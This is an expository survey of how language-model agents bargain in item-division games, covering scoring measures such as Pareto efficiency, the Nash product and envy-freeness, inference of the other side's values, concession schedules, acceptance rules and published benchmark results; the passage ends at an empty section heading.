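# How language-model agents negotiate over divisible goods

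## The item-division game and how its results are scored

In the item-division game, two parties bargain over how to share a small pool of objects. Each party knows what the objects are worth to itself, but at the start it has to guess which ones both sides want and which ones only one side wants. Researchers now give the game to agents built on large language models. These agents are programs that send the state of the game and the other side's messages to a model such as GPT or Claude, then carry out the move the model writes back.

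The game is a form of multi-issue bargaining, in which two parties settle several questions in one agreement. In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues describe this kind of bargaining as the de facto standard for teaching and research on negotiation in both the social sciences and computer science.

### The rules

Play starts with a pool of items that both agents can see, for example three books, two hats and one ball. Each agent also receives a private valuation, which is the number of points one unit of each item is worth to it. The agents then take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal, which ends the game, or making a new one. Each proposal assigns every unit to one agent or the other, and units cannot be split. Many versions also let the agents send free text.

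If the agents reach a deal, each scores the points for the units it receives. If they do not, each gets its walk-away value, which is zero in many versions. Negotiators call this the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which could be another job offer, another buyer, or going home with nothing.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, wrote the payoffs compactly. Let $q$ be the pool, $x$ the units that agent A receives, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ the two valuations, each a list with one entry per type of item. Then

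$$u_A = v_A \cdot x, \qquad u_B = v_B \cdot (q - x).$$

The dot means multiplying the number of units of each item by its points per unit and adding the results. Value is therefore strictly additive. A second hat is always worth as much as the first, and a left shoe is worth the same with or without the right one. Real goods often don't work this way, but additivity lets an experimenter score any deal exactly.

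Versions of the game differ in what counts as a deal. In Cao and colleagues' version, an agent accepts the last proposal, which then binds both sides. If the proposal asks for more units than the pool holds, both get nothing. In other versions, the players chat freely, and then each enters the division it believes they agreed on. If the entries differ, both score zero, so a "failure to agree" in these versions may be just a misunderstanding.

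### From a storage locker to language models

Today's experiments grew out of a storage-locker scenario in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015). Pairs of people had to divide the locker's contents: one antique painting, two art deco lamps and three vintage record albums. The study was mainly about conversational timing, meaning who speaks when and after how long a pause, but later work kept the structure of its payoffs. In one set of payoffs, both sides wanted the records most and the lamps next, so they had to compete for them. In another, one side wanted records most and the other lamps, so each could get its favourite. If a pair reached no agreement in fifteen minutes, each person received about what one unit of their favourite item would have paid.

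In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues replaced the contents of the locker with books, hats and balls. Each pool held five to seven units. The valuations were random within three limits: the whole pool was worth 10 points to each side, every item was worth something to at least one side, and some items were worth something to both. These limits make it impossible for both sides to score 10. The researchers trained negotiating networks on 5,808 dialogues between online workers, which covered 2,236 different combinations of pool and valuations. After ten turns, a player could end the negotiation without a deal, and both sides then scored zero. Cao and colleagues later changed the items to peppers, cherries and strawberries and trained their agents without human data. They also drew the number of turns at random so that no player could wait for a known last turn to make a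 lopsided offer.

A general-purpose language model needs no special training to play, because a prompt can state the rules, the pool and the private values. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) prompted models this way, using the pools of Lewis and colleagues. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) modified the game to allow more possible situations and included it among eight contests for 17 models. Each pair of models played 20 matches, and each model opened half of them. *MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 combinations of pool and valuations and played each one twice, reversing who made the first offer. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) treated each language model as a strategy in a larger game and looked for that game's equilibria, which are mixtures of models from which no player would gain by switching.

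### A worked example

Take the pool of three books, two hats and one ball. The two agents value it as follows.

| Item | Units | A's points per unit | B's points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hat | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The whole pool is worth 10 to A (3 + 6 + 1) and 10 to B (6 + 2 + 2). There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to divide it.

In one deal that looks fair, A gets a hat, a book and the ball, and B gets two books and a hat. A scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and B scores 4 + 1 = 5, so each gets half of its maximum possible score.

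If A instead gets both hats and B gets everything else, A scores 6 and B scores 8, so both do better than in the first deal. A gives up a book and the ball, which are worth 2 points to A and 4 to B, and gains a hat, which is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. Negotiators call this kind of trade across items logrolling. Neither agent can find the trade from its own values alone, because A's values don't show that hats are worth little to B, and B's don't show that they are worth a lot to A.

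### How this differs from haggling over a price

In the most familiar kind of negotiation, a buyer and a seller bargain over a single price. Suppose the buyer would pay up to 60 and the seller would take as little as 40. At a price $p$, the buyer gains $60 - p$ and the seller gains $p - 40$. The two gains always add up to 20, so any extra money one side gets comes from the other. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game of this form.

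Every price between 40 and 60 is therefore equally efficient, and agents waste value only by failing to make a possible deal. A buyer gains from learning the lowest price the seller will accept, but has nothing to swap. In the item game, agents can agree and still waste a lot of value, as A and B do at 5 and 5.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) tests language models in negotiations with fixed and variable totals, using scenarios from business-school courses, and distinguishes "creating" value from "claiming" it. When students negotiated the price of a property with GPT-5, the total was fixed and only the shares could vary. GPT-5 took 60.3% on average. In the job-offer scenario, which had several terms to negotiate, the total also varied.

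The item game becomes equivalent to the price game when both players value the items identically. If B had A's valuation, the two players' scores would add up to 10 in all 24 splits, and one player could gain only if the other lost. The records-for-everyone condition of DeVault and colleagues came close to this. The room for trade in a pool depends on how much the two valuations differ, and a study's efficiency figures are hard to interpret if it does not report this.

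### Joint value and Pareto efficiency

Joint value is the sum of the two payoffs, $W = u_A + u_B$. To find its maximum, give each item to whichever side values it more:

$$W^{*} = \sum_{k} q_k \max(v_{A,k},\, v_{B,k}) = 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 14.$$

Efficiency is $W / W^{*}$. The deal at 6 and 8 has an efficiency of 14/14, or 100%, and the deal at 5 and 5 has an efficiency of 10/14, or about 71%.

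The 71% score overstates how well the agents bargained. Giving the entire pool to one agent also produces a joint value of 10, and choosing one of the 24 splits at random produces 10 on average. In this example, agents can therefore score 71% without trading, and only gains from 10 towards 14 measure bargaining. Cao and colleagues found a similarly high baseline. Self-interested agents that couldn't communicate still collected 77% of the maximum joint reward. Agents that could exchange only arbitrary symbols collected 75% by randomly alternating which of them took all the items.

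A split is Pareto efficient if no other split gives one side more without giving the other less. The 5–5 deal fails this test because 6–8 is better for both sides. Ten of the 24 splits pass. One of them gives A the whole pool, and it passes because B can gain only at A's expense, so Pareto efficiency doesn't measure fairness. The test is also pass-or-fail, so it doesn't distinguish a deal that misses by one point from a deal that wastes half the value.

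Pareto efficiency is a harder test in some games than in others. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examined a negotiation among several parties with 720 possible deals. Ignoring the rule on walk-away values, 705 of them were Pareto efficient, so an agent choosing a deal at random would have passed the test about 98% of the time.

Joint value does not measure how evenly the agents share the gains. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers over 30 models playing more than 5,000 games, including an item-allocation game. As the models became more capable, joint efficiency rose, and so did the surplus that stronger agents took from weaker ones. An efficiency score alone would miss this increase in the surplus taken from weaker agents.

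### The Nash product and the walk-away value

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one deal out of many. Take what each side gains over its walk-away value, $d_A$ or $d_B$, and multiply:

$$N = (u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

The best deal has the largest product of the two sides' gains. For a given total, the product is highest when the gains are equal, and it is zero when one side gains nothing, so it increases with both the size of the total and the evenness of the split. With walk-away values of zero, the 5–5 deal gives 25. The deal worth 6 to A and 8 to B gives 6 × 8 = 48, the highest possible here. If A gets one of B's books in addition to the two hats, the product is 7 × 6 = 42, and if B gets nothing, it is 0.

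If A has an outside offer worth 4 points, A should refuse anything below 4, and the number of splits that beat walking away for both sides falls from 22 to 12. Zhu and colleagues, like most of the field, call these splits the zone of possible agreement. The Nash product of the 6–8 deal becomes 2 × 8 = 16, while that of the 7–6 deal is 3 × 6 = 18, now the highest. By this measure, the outside offer gets A an extra book even though A never uses it. The 6–8 deal still has the highest joint value, so an experimenter has to decide which of the two deals an agent should aim for.

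If A's outside offer is worth 5, two deals, 7–6 and 8–4, tie at 12. The theory normally avoids such ties by assuming that the set of attainable payoffs is closed and convex, as *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) sets out. Convex means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. A set of 24 separate points is not convex. The agents could fill the gaps by tossing a coin to choose between two splits, but the usual rules don't give them a way to do this.

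Walk-away values also change efficiency scores. Zhu and colleagues count only the surplus, the part of each payoff above the walk-away value, and divide the total surplus by the largest possible total. When A can walk away with 4, the best deal creates a surplus of 10 and the 5–5 deal a surplus of 6. The 5–5 deal is then 60% efficient by their formula and 71% efficient on raw points. Percentages from two papers are comparable only if both measure payoffs from the same baseline.

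Averaging can mislead in a similar way. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores a bargaining agent by multiplying its expected payoff against a rational opponent by the opponent's expected payoff. If two agents take turns getting a whole pool worth 10 points, each averages 5, so the product of the averages is 25, the same as if they split every pool evenly. But the average of the products is zero, because one agent gets nothing in every game. The right figure depends on whether fairness has to hold in each deal or only in the long run.

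### Envy

A split is envy-free if each agent values its own share at least as highly as the other's share, using its own valuation for both:

$$v_A \cdot x \ge v_A \cdot (q - x) \quad \text{and} \quad v_B \cdot (q - x) \ge v_B \cdot x.$$

Because the pool is worth 10 to each agent, a deal is envy-free when each gets at least 5. The 6–8 deal is envy-free because A gets 6 points from the two hats and would get only 4 from B's books and ball, while B gets 8 and would get only 2 from the hats. The 5–5 deal is also envy-free, even though both agents do better under the 6–8 deal, so an envy-free deal is not always efficient.

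An agent can check whether it envies the other's share using only its own values, whereas joint value, Pareto efficiency and the Nash product require both agents' values. At 5–5, A and B can each verify that they would not swap shares, but neither can tell that another division would raise their joint value by four points.

Sometimes no envy-free split exists. If the pool is a single ball that both agents want, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Theorists therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item, which requires that if one agent envies the other's share, removing some single unit from that share would end the envy. Suppose A takes both hats and two books, for a payoff of 8 to A and 4 to B. B values A's share at 6 and envies it. Without one of the books, A's share would be worth 4 to B, the same as B's own, so the split meets the weaker standard.

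When values are additive, there is always a split that is envy-free up to one unit. The agents can reach it by taking turns picking units, each choosing the remaining unit it values most. The first picker never envies the second, because it values each of its picks at least as much as the pick that follows. The same reasoning shows that the second picker doesn't envy the first if the first picker's first unit is ignored.

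The table sets six of the 24 splits side by side, with walk-away values of zero.

| A receives | A | B | Joint value | Pareto efficient | Nash product | Envy-free | Up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hat, 1 book, ball | 5 | 5 | 10 | no | 25 | yes | yes |
| 2 hats | 6 | 8 | 14 | yes | 48 | yes | yes |
| 2 hats, 1 book | 7 | 6 | 13 | yes | 42 | yes | yes |
| 2 hats, 2 books | 8 | 4 | 12 | yes | 32 | no | yes |
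| 1 hat | 3 | 9 | 12 | yes | 27 | no | no |
| everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes | 0 | no | no |

Contests between models often use a simpler measure than any of these. Lin and colleagues divide the points an agent earned by the most it could have earned, and Li and colleagues also use a payoff ratio. This is a sensible way to rank competitors, but A scores higher at 8–4 than at 6–8, and its score doesn't reflect the two-point drop in the joint total.

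### Why agreement rate says little

The easiest result to report is the agreement rate, the share of games that end in a deal. When walk-away values are zero, almost any deal is better than none, and an agent that accepts every offer will have an agreement rate close to 100%. In the example, suppose A gets the books and the ball and B gets the hats. Each gets what it wants least and they score 4 and 2, but this deal raises the agreement rate as much as one in which they score 6 and 8.

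Agreement rates barely separated strong agents in a price-haggling study by Zhang and colleagues, who ran 13 language models through 1,800 games each against the same simulated counterpart. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals and captured 52% of the available surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. A mechanical rule that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with every offer also closed 99.9%, but captured 39%. Agreement also shouldn't be treated as success in itself because a third of the games had no price acceptable to both sides, and a deal in those games would have been a mistake.

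In that game a poor deal for one side is a good deal for the other, but when the parties divide items, both can get a poor deal. Lewis and colleagues trained a network to imitate their human dialogues and let it bargain with a copy of itself. The copies reached a deal in 87.9% of games, compared with 80.1% for the humans, but only 49.6% of the copies' deals were Pareto efficient, compared with 76.9% of the human ones. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 44% of the copies' games ended in an efficient deal, compared with about 62% of the human games.

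Scoring only the games that end in a deal can mislead. When the hardest bargainer that Lewis and colleagues built reached a deal with a person, the deal was efficient 82.4% of the time, the highest rate of any of their agents. But people walked away from it so often that it reached a deal in only 57.2% of games. About 47% of all its games therefore ended in an efficient deal, compared with 51% for the simple imitation agent with human partners. An agent's results should include either both its agreement rate and the quality of its deals, or an average over all games that counts the failures.

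Even a full set of outcome scores can miss differences in how agents bargain, since different behavior could produce similar total surpluses. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which update explicit probabilities as they play, under identical conditions. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often refused offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models traded cautiously and accepted most offers.

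## How agents infer the other side's values and build proposals

To build a proposal, an agent works out what each possible share is worth to itself, infers what the other side values, and picks an opening demand. If the other side rejects it, the agent decides what to change. Older negotiation programs handle these four steps in separate pieces of code, while a language model usually does them all in one passage of reasoning. A mistake in any step can lead to a bad proposal, and most experiments score only the result, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

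### Valuing the shares

In the earlier example, the pool has three books, two hats and a ball, worth 1, 3 and 1 points per unit to A and 2, 1 and 2 to B. An agent could list all 24 splits and rank them by its own points, but a pool with ten types of item and five units of each would have more than 60 million splits.

An agent may propose an invalid division. If A proposes two books and both hats for itself, and two books and the ball for B, it hands out four books when the pool holds three. A few lines of code can catch this by checking that the two shares of each item add up to the number in the pool. The penalty depends on the rules. In Cao and colleagues' game, asking for too much left both sides with nothing, whereas Lin and colleagues have the model make a new proposal, so it loses no points for the mistake. Invalid divisions can be very rare. Li and colleagues asked for answers in a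 fixed machine-readable format, and could read and score at least 99.2% of the negotiation outputs from every method they tested.

A valid division that the agent has valued wrongly is harder to notice. In *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game, agents followed the phases of play and submitted well-formed trades, but sometimes valued ships above what the rules implied. They may have done so because ships are used to bid in the game's auctions. The researchers selected ship trades for a qualitative audit, so the finding gives no error rate. Lin and colleagues' prompt has the model write down the total value of the items it would get, which lets an experimenter check the arithmetic separately from the choice. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) counts "wrong deals", which are proposals worth less to the proposer than its own minimum. If A could get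 4 points elsewhere, its proposal to keep just one hat, worth 3 points, would be a valid division but a wrong deal.

### Working out what the other side wants

Suppose A knows only that the whole pool is worth 10 to B and that points are whole numbers. Writing $b$, $h$ and $l$ for B's points per book, hat and ball, A knows that

$$3b + 2h + l = 10.$$

This has 14 solutions.

| Points per hat | Possible points per book and for the ball |
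|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 10, 1 and 7, 2 and 4, 3 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 8, 1 and 5, 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 0 and 6, 1 and 3, 2 and 0 |
| 3 | 0 and 4, 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 2 |
| 5 | 0 and 0 |

B opens by demanding everything except one hat. If B gives up the unit it values least, it values a hat no more than a book or the ball. Only six valuations fit: all four in the first row, and two in the second row. One of those two values a book at 1 and the ball at 5. The other, which is B's true valuation, values each at 2.

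Suppose A treats the six remaining valuations as equally likely and expects B to accept any share worth at least 5 points. If A proposes to keep two hats and a book, B would accept under all six, so A can expect its full 7 points. Before B's opening, B would have accepted that proposal under only 9 of the 14 possible valuations. Asking for a second book would bring A 8 points if B accepted, but B would do so under only four of the six, for an average of 5.3. A can also use the remaining valuations to choose between asking for a book and asking for the ball. Two hats and the ball are also worth 7 to A, but B would then get three books, which are worth at least 5 points under only three of the six.

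A's best proposal here is the 7–6 deal, even though the 6–8 deal has the highest joint value. Better inference lets an agent claim more for itself, but it doesn't always raise the joint value.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, use entropy to measure a negotiator's remaining uncertainty. When all remaining possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so B's opening cuts A's uncertainty from 3.8 bits to 2.6. They had 32 people negotiate a rental contract with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues. People's payoffs held steady up to three issues and fell sharply beyond that. A display that did the Bayesian updating for them and showed where agreement was still likely prevented most of the fall.

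A bluff by B would lead A to the wrong inference. Suppose B opens by demanding everything except one book, as if hats mattered more to it. The same reasoning now leaves nine valuations, none of them the true one. On the same assumptions as before, A's best proposal is to keep all three books and one hat, which is worth 6 to A. B would get a hat and the ball, worth 3 to it, whereas an honest opening would have brought an offer worth 6. The bluff helps B only if it can then trade the hat, whose value it had exaggerated, for the books, which would bring the two agents to the 6–8 deal.

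### The opening demand and the concession schedule

A belief about B's values helps A choose items, but it doesn't determine how high A should start or how fast A should come down. Nobody has computed the best opening demand or pace of concessions for the item game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes bargaining among the ten games on which Google DeepMind and Kaggle now compare language models. It lists bargaining as unsolved, with a small advantage for whoever proposes first.

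The usual yardstick is therefore a set of simple schedules from the 1990s, in which an agent's demand depends only on the clock. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form. In its simplest version, the least an agent demands at time $t$, with a deadline at $T$, is

$$u(t) = P_{\min} + (P_{\max} - P_{\min})\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^{1/c}\right).$$

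The demand starts at $P_{\max}$ and reaches $P_{\min}$ at the deadline. The number $c$ controls how early the agent concedes. An agent with $c$ above 1 concedes early and is called a conceder, while one with $c$ below 1 concedes late and is called "Boulware". If A starts at 10 points, will go down to 5 and has ten rounds, the schedules look like this.

| Round | Conceder ($c = 5$) | Steady ($c = 1$) | Boulware ($c = 0.2$) |
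|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The conceder makes almost two thirds of its total concession in the first round. The Boulware agent has given up less than 4% of its range by half-time and makes about 40% of its concession in the last round. (Some papers attach the two names the other way round, so it is safer to go by the formula.)

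A schedule fixes how many points to ask for, but not which items. A can get exactly 7 points in three ways: two hats and a book, two hats and the ball, or one hat, three books and the ball. B's share is worth 6 in the first two cases and 1 in the third. If A has a sensible schedule but doesn't know B's values, it could easily make the third proposal, see B reject it, and conclude that it has to ask for fewer points, when it only had to ask for different items.

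Other classical programs react to the opponent instead of the clock. A tit-for-tat agent answers each concession with one of similar size, but when values are hidden, it can measure that size only in its own points. If B moves from offering A one hat to offering both, A gains 3 points, though B gives up only 1. If A then conceded 3 points in return, it would give up three times as much as B did. *ChargingBoul* (2025), a program built for negotiation competitions, estimates which schedule its opponent is following and adapts to it. Late in the negotiation, it lowers its own minimum from 0.5 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 if the opponent looks like a Boulware agent, but not if the opponent never moves or is already conceding.

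### How language models open and concede

Language models don't follow these curves closely. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models haggle over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Each model played 100 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared its offers with people's offers in the same scenario. Curves fitted to the offers placed human buyers and sellers close to the midpoint of $230,000, while the buyers of all four models anchored at $225,000, the seller's minimum. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the typical deal also closed there, so the seller gained nothing over that minimum. Several of the models' sellers had revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

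The models also timed their concessions differently from people. People held firm for most of the negotiation, then conceded in a short burst. On an index that is near 0 for steady concessions and near 1 for a single burst, human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini's buyers 0.008. When Shah and colleagues varied the time pressure and the walk-away options, the models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one, though GPT-4.1-nano was a partial exception. These were all small models, so the paper's claim that better models don't negotiate better needs testing on a wider range of models.

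In many benchmarks, the prompt sets part of the model's concession schedule. In their prompt, Lin and colleagues suggest proposing aggressive divisions in early rounds and more cooperative ones after about round eight, but never asking for less than half the pool's value. They also suggest hiding valued items at first. Li and colleagues tell the model to open with an ambitious offer. A concession curve measured under such instructions reflects how well a model follows advice as much as how it bargains.

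Slow concessions matter most when delay reduces the value of a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply contracts in which the parties had private information and rational agents should in theory agree within two rounds. The language models reached a deal in 98.9% of cases and took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a Bayesian benchmark. Their deals captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before losses from delay and 66.2% after those losses, while the benchmark captured 96.4% after them. Most of the surplus the models lost was therefore due to delay.

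### Keeping the belief outside the model

One response is to give the model a set procedure for inferring the other side's values. In 2024 Wenyue Hua and colleagues built such a workflow for *Game-theoretic LLM* and tested it with GPT-4o, o1 and two Claude 3-generation models. The agent keeps a belief about the other side's possible valuations, updates it as offers and messages arrive, and looks for a proposal in which neither side would prefer the other's share. In the example, A would consider the six valuations still possible after B's opening. Two hats and a book would pass this test under all six, because each side would get at least 5 points.

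With the workflow, the models came close to the best possible allocations. The researchers also had an agent with the workflow play one without it, and they treat whether to adopt it as a separate strategic question. The choice is strategic because an agent that looks only for envy-free proposals will not ask for the 8–4 deal in the example, but its opponent can still make an equally lopsided demand.

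Later systems moved more of the work out of the language model. *ASTRA* (2025) asks the other side about its priorities, checks the answers and offers for inconsistencies, and passes the design of the offer to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for maximising a sum under constraints. In a simple version of this approach, the solver would look for the share $x$ that maximises

$$v_A \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{v}_B \cdot (q - x) \ge m,$$

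where $\hat{v}_B$ is the estimate of B's values and $m$ is what B is expected to insist on. With the right estimate and $m = 5$, the answer is two hats and one and a half books, worth 7.5 to A. Since nobody can split a book, A has to settle for 7. The solver won't make arithmetic errors, but its offer can only be as good as the estimate of B's values.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, concentrate on that estimate. Their program gives each candidate valuation a probability and multiplies it by two numbers after every turn. The first measures how well the latest offer fits the valuation, given how much the other side should be demanding by then. B's opening demand for everything but a hat is worth 9 points to B under its true valuation, but would be worth 5 if B valued only hats. If A expects an opening demand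 of around 10 and allows for a typical deviation of 2, the offer is about 20 times as likely under the true valuation. The calculation assumes a concession schedule, so a modest opening demand will skew the estimate.

The second number comes from what the other side writes. A language model turns each message into a simple statement, such as "prefers hats", and the program assumes that the probability of the other side saying this equals the item's share of the total value. Hats make up 2 of B's 10 points, so B would say it with a probability of 0.2. If B falsely claimed to prefer hats when all 14 valuations were equally likely, the probability of the true valuation would fall from 7% to 4%, and that of "only hats" would rise from 7% to 21%. The true valuation would still be possible, and later offers could raise its probability again. Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly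 sincere, and suggest that a future version could give less weight to statements that conflict with offers.

They tested the method with GPT-4.1 in the six-party game, where all six parties could accept only three of the 720 possible deals. In 500 runs of each method, all six agreed in 37% of games with plain prompting, 56% when every agent kept a belief based on offers alone, and 62% with the full method, which also used messages. The rate was only 32% when every agent instead had the language model guess the others' scores directly. More accurate estimates of those scores did not by themselves produce better deals, since the lead agent's mean squared error was 163 with direct guesses, compared with 189 using offers alone and 159 using the full method.

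### Knowing the values without profiting from them

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested the effect of telling agents what the other side wanted. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B bargained over the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, interior and warranty. The weights on these terms were drawn at random for each side. In some conditions, an agent's prompt contained a ranked list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal).

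| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

A seller given a list of the buyer's priorities scored lower than one without it, and the buyer scored higher. These scores cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failures count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears (0.57 without the list and 0.56 with it), and the seller's loss grows, with its score falling from 0.39 to 0.31. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, failures did not increase, and the buyer gained 0.070 while the seller lost 0.016. The size of the buyer's gain differed between the two models, but the seller did not benefit from the list with either.

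The informed agents' reasoning did reflect the information they were given. Cosentino and colleagues extracted statements about the other side from the models' reasoning and compared them with the other side's five most heavily weighted terms. Informed buyers, whose prompts listed these terms, passed 0.7 accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Agents without the list did better than chance but much worse than informed ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models can fail to use information they have than of how well they infer hidden values.

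The failure shows up in individual turns. When an agent moved towards something it believed the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer, and sometimes lost ground on them. It is as if A gave B another book, knowing that B likes books, without asking for a hat in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price followed the first price either side named much more closely than it followed the weight either side put on price. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had already found this kind of anchoring in an earlier generation of models.

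Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the missing step with a template. Before every offer, each agent had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and the package combining them. The template made no measurable difference to efficiency. Among informed agents, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal was 0.053 without it and 0.058 with it. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense alone, but the seller's undid the trade the buyer had proposed. Giving both sides the list of priorities did improve their joint result, reducing the distance from 0.084 to 0.053.

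Some of the accommodating behavior may come from the instructions. Every agent's prompt stressed that "making a deal is important" and, from turn 16, told it to converge on a deal. Informed agents were also told to leave the other side just enough to accept, which gave them competing goals. A test with neutral instructions and newer models would show how much of the failure comes from the models rather than the prompts.

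### Drafting a proposal as a team

Several copies of a model might correct each other's weak proposals. Li and colleagues tested this in *MASTraceBench*, using teams of agents built on Qwen3-32B. The benchmark traces how drafts change within a team before it sends an offer, not how offers change between bargaining rounds. Typically, three copies each draft a division, discuss or review the drafts, and settle on one. Their opponent is a single agent built on the same model. A game lasts up to ten rounds, and each round of delay cuts the payoffs by 5%.

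To score a draft, the researchers asked the opponent at that point in the game whether it would accept it. If so, the draft's score was the team's payoff as a share of the most the team could get. Otherwise, the score was zero. The researchers could then compare the team's final offer with the best of its first drafts.

Discussion seldom produced a better offer than the best first draft. After a round of debate, the final offer was better than that draft in 4.0% of cases and worse in 24.5%. When the copies reviewed each other's drafts, it was better in 6.6% and worse in 25.4%. The researchers' own method, CLEARS, breaks each draft into separate claims, has the copies endorse or challenge them, and builds an offer from the results. That offer was better than the best first draft in 11.2% of cases and worse in 15.2%.

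Teams still earned slightly more than a single agent. The single agent's payoff averaged 41.0% of its maximum, compared with 44.1% for debate and 45.2% for CLEARS. Debate used about 8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the single agent, and CLEARS used about 19 times as many. Debate mostly made the drafts more alike. All three copies ended with the same proposal in 75% of cases, compared with 6% when they worked independently. But all three had seen the same offers and rejections, so their discussion gave them no new evidence about what the other side valued.

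## How agents decide to accept, reject or walk away

An agent that receives a proposal can accept it or reject it and keep bargaining. Some versions of the game also let it leave and take its walk-away value. The agent can calculate the exact value of accepting from its own points, but it has to estimate the value of rejecting, which depends on the other side's next move.

### The acceptance rule

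Let $u_A(x)$ be the value to A of the share $x$ that B proposes for it, $d_A$ A's walk-away value, and $C_A$ its continuation value, the payoff A can expect if it rejects the proposal and bargaining goes on. A rational agent accepts when

$$u_A(x) \ge \max(d_A,\, C_A).$$

If the proposal falls short, A walks away when $d_A$ is larger than $C_A$ and makes a counterproposal when $C_A$ is larger.

Return to the pool of three books, two hats and a ball, which are worth 1, 3 and 1 points per unit to A. Suppose A has an outside offer worth 4 and each round of delay cuts all payoffs by 5%. If A rejects B's current proposal, it will ask for two hats and a book, worth 7, and it thinks B will agree with a probability of 0.6. If B refuses, bargaining ends and A falls back on its outside offer. Then

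$$C_A = 0.95 \times (0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 4) = 5.51.$$

A should accept two hats, worth 6, and reject a hat, a book and the ball, worth 5. If A thought B would agree with a probability of only 0.3, the continuation value would fall to about 4.7 and A should accept the 5. A should reject the 5 only if it thinks this probability is above about 0.42. Two agents with the same values and the same outside offer can therefore respond differently to the same proposal and both be rational. The continuation value also depends on the number of rounds left and the rule that ends the bargaining.

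When a proposal is worth exactly as much to an agent as the alternative, theorists usually assume that the agent accepts. Zhu and colleagues instead require a strict gain when they list the possible agreements in a scenario, because a party with nothing to gain may prefer to leave and avoid the effort and risk of a deal.

If delay doesn't reduce payoffs and the outside offer stays open, rejecting a proposal is never worse than walking away, since the agent can always leave later. But if each round of delay shrinks payoffs by 5%, an agent that expects nothing better than its outside offer of 4 points should leave at once, because waiting a round would cut the offer's value to 3.8.

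*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent that applies a version of the acceptance rule in code. In its bargaining game, players divide a sum that loses value each round. The agent calculates the share it could expect by continuing, reduces it for one round of delay, and multiplies the result by 0.9 to allow for the risk that no deal follows. With a sum of 100, an expected share of 60 and a 5% loss per round, it would accept any offer of at least $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 60 = 51.3$. It keeps this threshold between 40% and 70% of the sum, and lowers it late in the game, when the shrinking sum makes a stalemate worthless. To avoid holding out for too much, it never refuses an offer at or above the 90th percentile for its field of rivals. It never walks away, since in that game rejecting is at least as good as leaving.

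The same agent uses a simpler test when it haggles over a price. It generally accepts an offer that is better for it than the one it was about to make, and in the final round it accepts any gain. This test needs no estimate of the continuation value, but it depends on the agent's concession schedule, so an agent that plans to concede too fast will also accept offers that are too low.

### Two opposite errors

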